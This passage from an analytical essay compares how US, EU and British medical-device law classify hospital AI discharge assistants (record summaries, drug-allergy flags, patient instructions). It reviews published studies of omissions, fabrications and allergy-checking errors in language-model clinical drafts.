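Whether a function is a device therefore depends on whom it addresses. If the assistant drafts the hypothetical patient's instructions and a nurse checks them, the function can be treated as help with assembling discharge papers. If the hospital also lets the patient question the same model from home, and it advises her on whether to take ibuprofen for a sore back, that function is a device. FDA gives no example of a draft that reaches the nurse and the patient's phone at the same time, but it would be hard to argue that only the nurse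 was receiving the advice.

### Objections from both sides

In February 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, a group of software companies and other interested organisations, petitioned FDA to withdraw the 2022 guidance, arguing that the agency had added limits that Congress had not written. Section 520(o)(1)(E) indeed mentions neither urgency nor the number of options. In the 2026 version, FDA gave the critics much of what they wanted in practice but conceded little on the law, since a single recommendation still fails Criterion 3.

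The opposite worry is that FDA now relies too heavily on the clinician's review. Its guidance warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or miss something because no prompt appeared. Yet FDA addresses this bias only through disclosure and by excluding urgent tasks. A developer need not show that clinicians catch the software's errors. An assistant could disclose everything on the list above, and a doctor could still sign without reading any of it.

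Hospitals and doctors have an interest in this argument too. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups have lobbied FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, on the grounds that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. If they are right, the point applies even more strongly to an assistant outside device law, because FDA never assesses it. For discharge drafts, the provider groups' side seems to have the better case. The industry's complaint was about products that name one drug for a doctor to consider, which the doctor can see and question, whereas finding an omission in a discharge draft requires going back to the record.

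FDA has begun to consider generative models separately in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026. It would grade each function on the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong output and on the software's activity. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the activity scale, which runs from non-directive information, through directing an action and acting under a professional's supervision, to full autonomy. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products through FDA, reports two details relevant to discharge in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. Functions for patients might also rank as more dangerous, because patients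 cannot check the output.

None of this is policy yet, and FDA states that its discussion paper is not even draft guidance. Comments closed on 19 October, with more than 500 submitted, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper does not address which generative functions are devices, and warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but opposes applying them to software outside the legal definition of a device. As of December 2026, the January guidance still applies to discharge assistants.

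A language model that counts as a device can still be sold in the United States. Innolitics cites an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025, in which the model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol determines the rest under a clinician's supervision.

### The European Union

EU law has no equivalent of Criterion 4. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, even if it lets the clinician review the evidence.

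The allergy flag is therefore a device in the EU. The Court of Justice ruled on a very similar function in December 2017, in a case that the French trade association Snitem and Philips France brought over hospital prescribing software. The software used a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The court held that this function made it a medical device, even though it did not act on the patient's body. The case arose under the directive that preceded the 2017 regulation, but the reasoning also applies to the regulation.

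It is less clear whether software that writes summaries is a device. Under guidance revised in June 2025 by the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, software is not a device if it only stores, archives or transmits data, or performs a simple search. A model that rewrites forty notes as one page does more than that, and does it for an individual patient, so its status depends on whether its purpose is medical. A manufacturer can fairly claim an administrative purpose if it offers to save doctors typing, but not if it promises to bring out the findings that matter for treatment. Khan and Saeed's choice between a formalist and a functional reading matters most in cases like this, where the two products might run on identical code.

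Once software is a device, Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation determines its class. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa at least. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. Other software is in class I, except software that monitors the body. Manufacturers can generally certify class I software themselves, but software in class IIa or above needs an expensive examination by an independent assessor, known as a notified body.

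Penicillin can kill someone who is severely allergic to it, so a literal reading of Rule 11 would put the allergy flag in class III, the class for the riskiest devices. The Coordination Group's guidance softens this by linking the rule to the IMDRF scale. Information that drives the care of patients in a critical condition corresponds to class IIb, and information that only informs care to class IIa. A flag in a hospital-wide assistant falls in IMDRF category III, so it would be in class IIb.

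The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of duties. An AI system that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. The allergy flag would qualify, but a summary tool outside device law would not on this ground. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

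Linking each line of a draft to its source could help keep a function outside device regulation in the United States. In the EU, the function would be regulated anyway, but the links would help its manufacturer comply.

These duties do not yet bind anyone who makes or uses a discharge assistant. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the starting date for high-risk AI in regulated products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 at the latest. A month later it also proposed changes to the device regulation that would put some software in lower risk classes. The same changes would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk duties, including Article 14, would no longer apply to them directly. If the EU adopts these changes as proposed, its law will move somewhat closer to the American position.

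### Britain

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in Great Britain under regulations from 2002, while EU device rules apply in Northern Ireland. The most relevant British text is MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from 29 July on software that listens to clinical conversations and writes them up. One of its examples is a product that drafts a discharge summary or letter from the patient's record for a clinician to review and edit. MHRA does not regard this product as a device, provided the manufacturer does not intend it to derive or recommend new information that would affect the clinician's decisions. Since this reasoning depends on the product's purpose, not its technology, it should also apply to an assistant that does not listen to conversations.

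The exception for new information is narrower than it may sound. If the radiologist's report recommends a repeat scan in three months and the draft repeats this, the assistant is summarising. If the report only describes the nodule and the assistant works out the three months from a guideline, the assistant is recommending follow-up. The MHRA treats a summary with optional "generated insights", such as suggested diagnoses or follow-up, as a device, even if it carries an on-screen disclaimer that it is not one. The same applies to a product that saves its notes without review and orders tests by itself.

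Marketing alone can also make a product a medical device. In an MHRA example, a scribe that only summarises conversations is not a device, but an identical one is if its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". An error does not by itself create a new purpose, so a summary tool that fabricates a date for the repeat scan remains outside device law, even though the patient may act on the date. The MHRA still expects manufacturers to reduce such risks through design before they resort to warnings, and to consider what a reasonable user would expect of the product.

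The guidance does not mention allergy flags. It allows reminders about possibly missing data, but a warning that a prescribed drug may harm this patient goes further. MHRA's general position is that decision support may fall outside device law if it only provides reference information and clinicians rely on their own knowledge. The Snitem judgment also interpreted the old European directive on which the British regulations are still based. The flag is therefore probably a device in Britain too, but in a lower class, because the directive lacks the 2017 regulation's special rule for software. Under the directive, software that neither diagnoses nor treats directly generally falls into class I, which needs no outside certification.

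NHS England used to take a stricter view of summaries. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, under its earlier guidance, generative AI that went on to summarise a conversation could make a product a "high functionality medical device". The current version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* follows MHRA and leaves classification to it. Whether or not the product is a device, hospitals must still appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, audit the accuracy of the output and make sure that users approve it before anything further happens. They should also review each change in functionality in case it alters the product's legal status.

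An independent commission reported in September 2026 (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026), and the UK government accepted all 44 of its recommendations on 6 October (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026). This acceptance does not amend the regulations, so the 2002 rules and the July guidance still apply for now.

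### The same functions under three laws

The table classifies three functions of one hospital-wide assistant as of December 2026, on the assumption that a clinician reviews every output before it takes effect. "Probably" means that the conclusion is based on general rules because the regulator has given no matching example.

| Function | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
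| Summary of the record | Not a device if the clinician can independently review its basis, which is hard to show for omissions | Probably not a device if its purpose is only documentation; otherwise class IIa or higher | Not a device if it adds no new information or recommendation |
| Drug-allergy flag | Not a device if the clinician can independently review its basis | Device, probably class IIb; high-risk under the AI Act once those duties apply, unless the EU changes the rules first | Probably a device, class I |
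| Draft instructions for the patient | Probably not a device if the draft goes to a clinician who can review its basis; a device if the software advises the patient directly | Probably not a device if it only rewords the clinician's plan; class IIa or higher if it adds treatment advice | Probably not a device if it only rewords the clinician's plan; a device if it adds treatment advice |

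## Summarising the record: when leaving something out settles the matter

Device law is least strict about tools that only summarise the record. But a GP who doesn't know that a patient has a lung nodule cannot arrange a scan for it. If the assistant left the nodule out of its summary, there is a good case that the assistant determined whether the patient gets the scan.

### The argument from selection

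The argument has four steps:

1. The next clinician reads the discharge summary and not the record behind it.
2. That clinician therefore does not consider a fact that the summary leaves out.
3. Without the fact, the clinician also does not consider the tests or treatments that only make sense in light of it.
4. So whoever selects the facts narrows the next clinician's choice, sometimes to a single course of action.

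General practices largely work from the discharge summary. The English practices in Klepacz's study took their tasks from the requests in the summary. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) had doctors at a Dutch university hospital rate summaries without seeing the full record, and they note that primary care often uses summaries without it too.

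It is less certain that the GP won't consider a fact left out of the summary, because the fact can reach them by another route. The radiology department may write to the practice directly, or a ward doctor may have mentioned the nodule to the patient, who then asks about it.

Suppose the assistant's draft for the invented patient covers her pneumonia, her antibiotic and her apixaban but omits her lung nodule, and the ward doctor signs it. Had the summary mentioned the nodule, her GP could have booked the repeat scan, referred her to a lung clinic, or talked it over with her and agreed to leave it alone. Instead, the GP doesn't know about it and does nothing. The result is the same as a decision against the scan, except that nobody weighed the small chance of cancer against the trouble of another hospital visit.

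For the patient, it makes no difference whether someone rejected the scan or forgot it. "Decision" may still seem the wrong word for an omission, because the model did not compare scanning with not scanning, and a junior doctor who forgets to mention a nodule has not decided against a scan in the ordinary sense either. On the influence account, the assistant has in effect made the decision if the ward doctor reads only the draft, but not if the doctor compares the draft with the radiology reports and would have added the nodule.

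Most omissions don't decide what happens to the patient. Staff at the practice don't need to know which day the physiotherapist came. If the draft leaves out apixaban, the GP still has it on the patient's repeat prescription list and may well ring the ward to ask. But the GP has no other source for the nodule, which may cause no symptoms for a year or more.

A drafted summary can also open up choices by including details a doctor might have missed. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes the pilot in which doctors received drafts by email each morning. One draft highlighted a patient's anaemia, which had little to do with the reason for the stay but which the patient's own doctor needed to know about. April Liang, a hospital doctor and co-author of the study, had not been fully aware of such details and might have left the anaemia out of a summary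 written unaided.

### Colleagues, records and regulators

One objection is that clinicians have always relied on colleagues' summaries. Emergency doctors condense a patient's history and complaint into one sentence. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) describes these "one-liners" as an aid to rapid decision-making. Hardly anyone would say that the person who writes one has decided the treatment.

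Doctors have always had the same power as an assistant to settle a matter by leaving something out of a summary. But a junior doctor who writes a summary has usually met the patient, and a GP can ring up and ask why something is missing. A doctor who signed an assistant's draft may not know. Assistants should still be judged against the doctors who would otherwise write the summaries. An assistant that loses fewer important facts than a tired junior doctor makes patients safer, even if it loses some.

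The record also stays available, so the ward doctor can open any document in it before sign-off. This is a real safeguard, but it helps the GP much less. Even a GP with access to the hospital's system needs a reason to open a radiology report on a patient treated for pneumonia, and nothing in a summary that omits the nodule suggests a finding is missing. A wrong dose, by contrast, can look odd enough to prompt a check.

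The last objection is that regulators class summaries as support. Mehri and colleagues say their own tool is not a medical device under European rules because it documents care and plays no part in diagnosis or treatment. They may well be right about the law, but the law classifies a tool by its intended purpose, and nobody intends an omission. An omission also adds no new information, so it would not make the tool a device in Britain. Even on the international regulators' scale, an omission would rank lowest because a nodule left out of the summary triggers no action, although that lack of action is the problem.

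The argument therefore holds for particular facts, not for summaries in general. Leaving a fact out of a summary settles the matter when the fact would have changed what someone did, nobody else supplies it, and the clinician who signs would not notice it was missing. Studies of real drafts show roughly how often facts are left out, but few tracked the consequences.

### How often drafts leave things out

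*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative comparison. GPT-4 Turbo used the notes from 100 stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to write the narrative part of each discharge summary. Twenty-two senior doctors compared these drafts with the narratives physicians had written at the time, without knowing which was which. Fourteen of them, all hospital doctors, also checked both versions against the notes for errors.

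The reviewers showed no overall preference and rated quality about the same, at 3.67 out of 5 for the AI drafts and 3.77 for the physicians' narratives. But the AI drafts contained more errors, with an average of 2.91 against 1.82. Omissions account for about four-fifths of that difference, with 1.75 per AI draft and 0.86 per physician's narrative. Fabrications were about equally common (0.23 and 0.31), though some of those counted against the physicians may have been facts they knew but nobody had written down.

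Reviewers also rated the potential for harm on a scale from 0 to 7, where 1 means mild distress or inconvenience. The AI drafts averaged 0.84 and the physicians' narratives 0.36. Individual errors were similarly harmful in both groups, so the AI drafts probably scored worse because they contained more errors. Both averages are low, but across all 200 texts the reviewers found 11 errors that could cause permanent harm or worse. Six were in AI drafts and five in physicians' narratives, and ten of the 11 were omissions.

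Stanford's pilot tested drafts from MedAgentBrief, a tool that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in daily work. Over ten weeks in 2025, physicians used its text in 219 of 384 discharges (57%). They gave detailed feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and fabrications in 2%. They saw no potential for harm in 88 of these drafts.

These rates may be too favourable. Of the 100 drafts with feedback, physicians had found 88 good enough to use, although 43% of discharges went out without any AI text. They could also report only the omissions they noticed.

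The physicians judged one Stanford draft likely to cause moderate harm because of an omission. The draft correctly recorded that the patient had moved from intravenous antibiotics to tablets, but it did not mention that the nine-day course of treatment was complete, or that the tablets were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A doctor reading it could have mistaken the tablets for the rest of the treatment and stopped them. Independent reviewers later concluded that the draft had posed no risk, but the case shows how an omission can make an accurate sentence misleading.

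At Imperial, Goldsmith and colleagues followed their small trial with *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (2026), which covered 1,294 hospital stays. GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, wrote the summaries for about half of the stays, and clinicians wrote the rest. According to Imperial College London, 12 doctors who did not know the source would have signed 92% of the AI drafts with minor changes or none, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries. They also rated the AI drafts higher for accuracy and completeness.

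The AI drafts also had much better harm ratings. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that 26.2% of them scored 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect information in the clinical summary, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' versions. For the section with the plan and requested actions, the shares were 26.8% and 51.5%. But more than a quarter of the AI drafts still reached that score, so the result does not justify signing them unread.

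The Dutch study falls between these results. Mehri and colleagues compared 292 pairs of summaries, one by a physician and one by GPT-4o inside the hospital's record system. The AI versions were shorter (124 words on average against 204) and scored lower for completeness, higher for conciseness and about the same for correctness. The total scores were equal only because the study added the three ratings together, which let brevity make up for missing facts. Brevity would hardly make up for a missing nodule if the GP needed to know about it. Both raters said they would trust 95.5% of the physicians' versions and 85.3% of the AI versions in routine care. Both rejected nine AI versions and none of the physicians'.

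Results from emergency care look worse. Kornblith and colleagues checked summaries of 100 emergency visits at UCSF and found omissions in 47% of GPT-4's drafts, fabrications in 42% and inaccuracies in 10%. A third of GPT-4's drafts contained no error, compared with a tenth of those by the older GPT-3.5-turbo. The average harm score was 0.57 out of 7, and only three errors could have caused permanent harm or worse.

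| Study | Model | Missing information in AI drafts | Missing information in clinicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.75 omissions per draft | 0.86 omissions per summary |
| Mehri and colleagues | GPT-4o | Median completeness 4.5 out of 5 | Median completeness 5 out of 5 |
| Imperial College London | GPT-4o mini | Higher ratings for completeness | Lower ratings for completeness |
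| Stanford University | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Omissions in 25% of drafts with feedback | No comparison |
| Kornblith | GPT-4 | Omissions in 47% of drafts | No comparison |

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results of a preprint from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, on a tool supplied by the record-system company Epic. Bodanki and colleagues examined 706 summaries from seven hospitals and found that the tool had used, on average, only 5.8% of the patient's available notes. The omissions may matter less than that figure suggests, since hospital notes repeat one another and many are irrelevant. But the software had set aside about 94% of the notes before any clinician saw a draft.

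The Mount Sinai team also had the tool generate some summaries twice. Only 37.9% of the 385 pairs had the same meaning. Whether a summary mentions the invented patient's nodule could therefore vary from one run to the next. This is evidence against the idea that the software has judged which facts matter.

### Why the results differ

Length of stay is part of the explanation. Williams and colleagues left out stays with very long notes, and the Imperial patients had a median age of 46, with half staying three days or less. Neither group closely resembles a 74-year-old with several conditions and a relevant letter from 2019. Long stays may be harder for models to summarise, but human authors struggle with them too. *Exploring the Potential of ChatGPT for the Summarization of Patient Medical Histories* (Karino, So and colleagues, 2025) compared 68 pairs of summaries at a Tokyo hospital. Junior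 doctors beat ChatGPT on accuracy and completeness overall, but not significantly for stays of more than three months. There were only 12 of those, too few to show that the two were equally good. ChatGPT also worked from interim summaries, so somebody had already selected the facts.

The human summaries vary at least as much as the models. At Imperial, 30% of the clinicians' own summaries needed more than minor changes, so GPT-4o mini was compared with a weak standard. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cites more than fifteen years of research that found ordinary discharge reports were often incomplete or late. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, a study of 100 admissions, physicians editing summaries to a set standard changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the text by other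 physicians, although the AI text contained more fabrications. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated GP records, found 11 errors in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'.

Other comparisons favour people. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomised trial with simulated cases, unedited AI drafts scored lowest on most measures, and clinicians working with AI scored highest. Imperial's figures therefore don't show that models now write better summaries than doctors in every hospital. Where doctors already write good summaries, a hospital has less to gain from using a model, and its summaries could get worse.

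The reliability of findings on omissions also depends on whether the raters could see the record. Mehri's raters could not. They could notice when only one version in a pair mentioned a nodule, but not when both left it out. They reported no fabrications, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because they could not check plausible statements against the record. The reviewers at UCSF and Imperial did have the record, so their findings on omissions deserve more weight.

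Raters disagree even when they have the same documents. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (2026), 31 Belgian clinicians judged summaries of the same 30 letters item by item. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two raters, is 0 when they agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The median kappa was 0.36. Agreement was lowest on medicines, where it matters most.

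Error rates also depend on the unit being counted. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues, who checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written clinical notes and found fabrications in 1.47% of them. Kornblith's 42% looks far higher, but most of the gap may arise because it is a share of summaries rather than sentences. If a summary has 30 sentences and each independently has a 1.47% chance of containing a fabrication, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36%.

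The Mount Sinai figure is much higher than Williams's even when both are counted per summary. A program at Mount Sinai split 671 summaries into 40,452 small statements and flagged 11.79% of them as fabricated, or about seven per summary, while the doctors in Williams's study found 0.23 per summary. The tools differ, which may explain part of the gap, but the program probably also counted many small mismatches that a doctor reading for clinical relevance would ignore. It agreed with physicians on 97% of statements, but the team tested this on only five summaries. Yesil Science's conclusion that the tool invented nearly one in eight clinical facts is therefore too confident.

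Researchers also classify errors differently. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* counts as a hallucination a summary that described a patient's aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) as "severe" when the record listed it as "moderate". Under the definitions used here, that is an inaccuracy, because the patient did have the valve disease. Under either classification, the ten physicians in the study complained of missing or confusing information more often than of hallucinations.

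Omissions are the hardest errors to count because every summary leaves out most of the record. A missing fact is an error only if it mattered, which someone has to judge. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), from the Stanford group, proposes that clinicians first list the key facts a summary must contain. Several language models then vote on whether each fact is there, and the researchers compared these votes with the majority view of seven physicians. The method still relies on clinicians to select the facts that matter, but they do so before the summary is checked. The models can easily check for "repeat scan for lung nodule" if a clinician has listed it, but a clinician who never opened the radiologist's report would not have done so.

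### Which facts get lost

Mehri and colleagues examined the 20 AI summaries that scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Ten lacked parts of the clinical course, nine the management plan and seven further diagnostic tests. Five lacked information about medicines, and five lacked the diagnosis or working diagnosis. In Kornblith's study, omissions were mostly in the patient's account of the problem and the examination findings, while fabrications and inaccuracies were most common in the plan. In the Belgian study, missing information was the most frequent error in every section.

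These categories are broad, and none of the studies counted the more specific omissions that worry clinicians. Facts that look minor or unfinished in the notes are probably the most likely to be left out.

For example, doctors have good reasons for expressing diagnostic uncertainty with "possible" and "cannot exclude", but a short summary reads better without these words. The invented patient's allergy entry is "penicillin, reaction unknown", and a model could easily shorten it to "penicillin allergy", which would remove the GP's only hint that the allergy might not be real. Models can also give a neater explanation than the record supports. In the study of simulated GP records, one AI summary attributed a higher dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, to worsening control of the disease. In fact the patient had tolerated the starting dose and had not yet had the blood test that would have shown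 worsening control.

A summary can easily omit stable chronic conditions because little happens to them in hospital. The prompt for the Dutch tool included an instruction to concentrate on relevant events of the stay and omit routine details. The patient's atrial fibrillation caused no trouble while she had pneumonia, so the notes may barely mention it after the first day. If the summary omits it, apixaban is listed without a reason, and a new GP might question whether she still needs the drug. Despite this risk, the medical history section had the best content scores in the Belgian study, but the model there summarised finished discharge letters, in which a doctor had already set out the history.

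Pending results and recommended follow-up leave even less text in the record. A pending test may appear only as an order, and a recommendation may appear once, at the end of a radiologist's report. In these cases, the records the software gives the model matter more than how well the model writes. Stanford's tool worked from the admission note and the daily progress notes. The Dutch tool received imaging findings only where a clinician had written them into a note. If nobody had copied the recommendation about the nodule into the notes, neither tool could have included it.

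The newest publicly named model in these studies is Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and several of the others date from 2023 or 2024. OpenAI and Google have since released newer generations, which would probably misread fewer notes and handle long stays better, so the error rates above may overstate those of a tool that a hospital buys today. Stanford switched off its own tool in April 2026 to make way for one from its record-system supplier, and its researchers now plan a way to evaluate such products. Given the nodule case, they would do well to check first whether the product reads radiology reports.

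## Flagging a drug-allergy conflict and resolving it

Hospitals have run drug-allergy checks for more than twenty years, but the checks produce so many warnings that clinicians dismiss most of them. A language model could improve these checks because it can read the notes that explain an allergy entry. But it can also go beyond flagging a conflict and resolve the conflict itself.

### How a conventional check works

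A conventional allergy check looks up two coded entries in a drug database, the drug a clinician is ordering and the substance in the patient's allergy field, and interrupts the order if they match. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes the version at a large hospital in Alabama, which recognises three kinds of match. In a "definite" match, the two drugs are the same. In a "probable" match, they differ but belong to the same class, like codeine and morphine. A "possible" match links drugs from different classes because a patient allergic to one might react to the other. The prescriber can accept the alert or override it and pick a reason from a list.

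For the invented patient, a check by drug class would match co-amoxiclav with "penicillin". This kind of check does not use the words "reaction unknown" and cannot read the 2019 letter.

In 2023 the Alabama system produced 101,492 allergy alerts for 9,111 patients, about 11 each, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list.

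Vague entries are one reason for so many alerts. Most record systems make details of the reaction optional, and according to *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling*, 30–50% of allergy labels lack the information needed to judge the patient's risk. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (Elkhalifa, Devey and colleagues, 2026) traces many penicillin labels to a childhood rash or stomach upset that nobody investigated. Most of these labels prove wrong when specialists test the patient. *Impact Assessment of the Allergy Fact Checker* cites figures of 95–99% in American and Australian studies and 77–91% in the EU.

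Many other entries record an intolerance, such as nausea from codeine, which is an unpleasant side effect. An allergy is an immune reaction and can kill, but staff enter both in the same field. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) examined ten years of opioid alerts at two Boston hospitals and found that 38.2% of the recorded reactions did not involve the immune system.

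The database's rules on cross-reactivity (an allergy to one drug causing a reaction to a related one) add more alerts, and some of these rules are out of date. Opioids caused more than half of the Alabama alerts, although the risk of cross-reaction between natural and synthetic opioids is low.

### Whether clinicians were right to override

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. Clinicians had overridden between 46% and 95% of allergy alerts, and reviewers judged between 63.4% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. Usually, this judgment meant that a pharmacist or doctor had checked the chart and accepted the prescriber's reason, such as the patient having tolerated the drug before. Reviewers judged drug-interaction overrides appropriate less often, and in some studies hardly ever.

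However, in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, reviewers assessed 307 alerts and found that drug-allergy alerts were among those clinicians had most often been wrong to override. Clinicians get little feedback on such mistakes. *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* reports that one institution's rate of anaphylaxis, the most dangerous kind of allergic reaction, was 18.6 cases per 100,000 exposures to antimicrobial drugs. The rate must be higher among patients who are truly allergic, but a doctor could still override alerts carelessly for years without seeing a patient harmed.

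Many of the Alabama overrides also appear to have involved no judgement. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. Doctors there told the researchers informally that they often expect the alert and pick any override reason, such as the default. Habitually dismissing warnings because most are irrelevant is called alert fatigue. Because of it, a high override rate does not by itself show that the alerts were unimportant.

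### What a language model adds

A language model can use information that the coded fields lack. *HELIOT* (De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis, 2024) describes an allergy checker built on GPT-4o. The software looks up the prescribed drug's ingredients in a database, gives them to the model with the patient's notes, and prompts it to classify the case. If the notes describe a dangerous reaction to a related drug, the system interrupts the prescriber. It shows a less intrusive notice for a side effect such as nausea, and no alert if the patient has since tolerated the prescribed drug.

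The researchers tested the model on 1,000 synthetic cases, and it classified them almost perfectly. It interrupted the prescriber in 455 cases, compared with 959 for a conventional system, but the conventional figure seems to assume an interruption for every relevant reaction, even a mild one. The researchers also generated the notes to fit the same categories the model had to assign, and real notes are much less tidy. In 355 cases, as in the invented patient's, the record showed a reaction to a related drug and evidence that the patient later tolerated the prescribed one.

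Software can now read allergen names with little difficulty. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer et al., 2026) describes extracting the contents of about 300,000 real discharge summaries, using fixed rules where possible and Gemini models elsewhere. Doctors who checked a sample found that 99.8% of the allergen names were correct. They did not test whether the software interpreted the reactions correctly or could detect a conflict with a prescription.

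Old documents matter because clinicians don't reliably update the allergy list. *Reconciling Allergy Information in the Electronic Health Record After a Drug Challenge* (Lo, Varghese and colleagues, 2022) found that this was true even after supervised tests in which a patient takes the suspected drug. Software could find contradictions between old letters and the allergy list, but not if it searches only records from the current stay, as Imperial's did.

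### What it can get wrong

A model can overlook an allergy listed in its prompt. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,547 multiple-choice questions, based on real hospital records, about which drugs to prescribe next. No model chose exactly the right set of drugs in more than half of the questions. In one case GPT-5.4 prescribed enoxaparin, a form of heparin, to a patient with a documented heparin allergy. Such errors rarely came from missing knowledge. When the researchers repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt, two smaller Gemini models corrected 117 of their 137 allergy errors. A hospital could therefore reduce this risk simply by running the allergy check as a separate step with the list placed last.

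*RxEval* treats every recorded allergy as real. In one of its worked examples, co-amoxiclav is a tempting wrong answer for a patient with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy, but it may well be the right drug for the invented patient. A model could do well on this test by always following the label, which would be safe but would not address the hospital's main problem with penicillin labels.

Brand names cause a different kind of error. Nothing in the name Augmentin, a brand of co-amoxiclav, suggests penicillin. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that wrongly took Monomil XL, a British brand of a heart drug, to contain clopidogrel in one case, and to be an opioid and a calcium channel blocker in two others. *LABEL* (2026) suggests a more general reason for gaps in drug knowledge: the text models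 learn from may record what a drug treats more often than when it is dangerous. It recommends sending safety questions to structured databases, as *HELIOT* does for ingredients.

A model can also invent a reaction. Elkhalifa and colleagues warn that fabrication is a particular danger when the record is sparse. An entry such as "penicillin, reaction unknown" has very little detail. If the assistant changes it to "penicillin (rash)", the allergy looks mild, and a later doctor may take a risk that the record does not support.

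The hardest error to spot is trusting the wrong entry when two conflict. The 2019 letter casts doubt on the invented patient's allergy only if the allergy entry is older than the letter. If staff added the entry in 2021 after a reaction, the letter is out of date. Normand and colleagues also found that their model sometimes treated a prescription as proof that the patient had taken the drug. The letter reports a completed course, which is better evidence than a prescription, but a model might not distinguish between the two.

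### How well models check medicines

The NHS study is the most realistic of these tests. Normand and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England, and an experienced clinician judged the results. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a medication problem and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who had none. But its full output was correct for only 130 patients (46.9%), because it often got some of the problems wrong or proposed the wrong response. Only 25 of the 178 failures were factual errors. Most of the others came from applying a rule without considering the individual patient or acting before gathering information. The clinician saw the model's answer while judging it, which probably inflated the results.

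In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) had six pharmacists in Singapore review fictional cases from 16 specialties, with and without help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The cases contained 91 prescribing errors. The pharmacists identified 61% of the errors with the model and 46% without it, a large difference but not a statistically significant one with so few participants (p = 0.38). Pharmacists with the model caught 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm, while the model alone caught 52%. With the model's help, the pharmacists' accuracy on wrong doses fell from 52% to 43%.

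Ong and colleagues also gave their models access to the hospital's drug guides, which helped four of the five models but not the best one. *LABEL*'s advice may therefore depend on how the lookup works. Looking up one product's ingredients in a database is much simpler than finding the relevant passage in a guideline.

Scores are lower for older models and on different tests. In the simulated consultations of *RxSafeBench* (2025), the best open model, DeepSeek-R1, correctly answered 59% of the contraindication cases and 38% of the drug-interaction cases.

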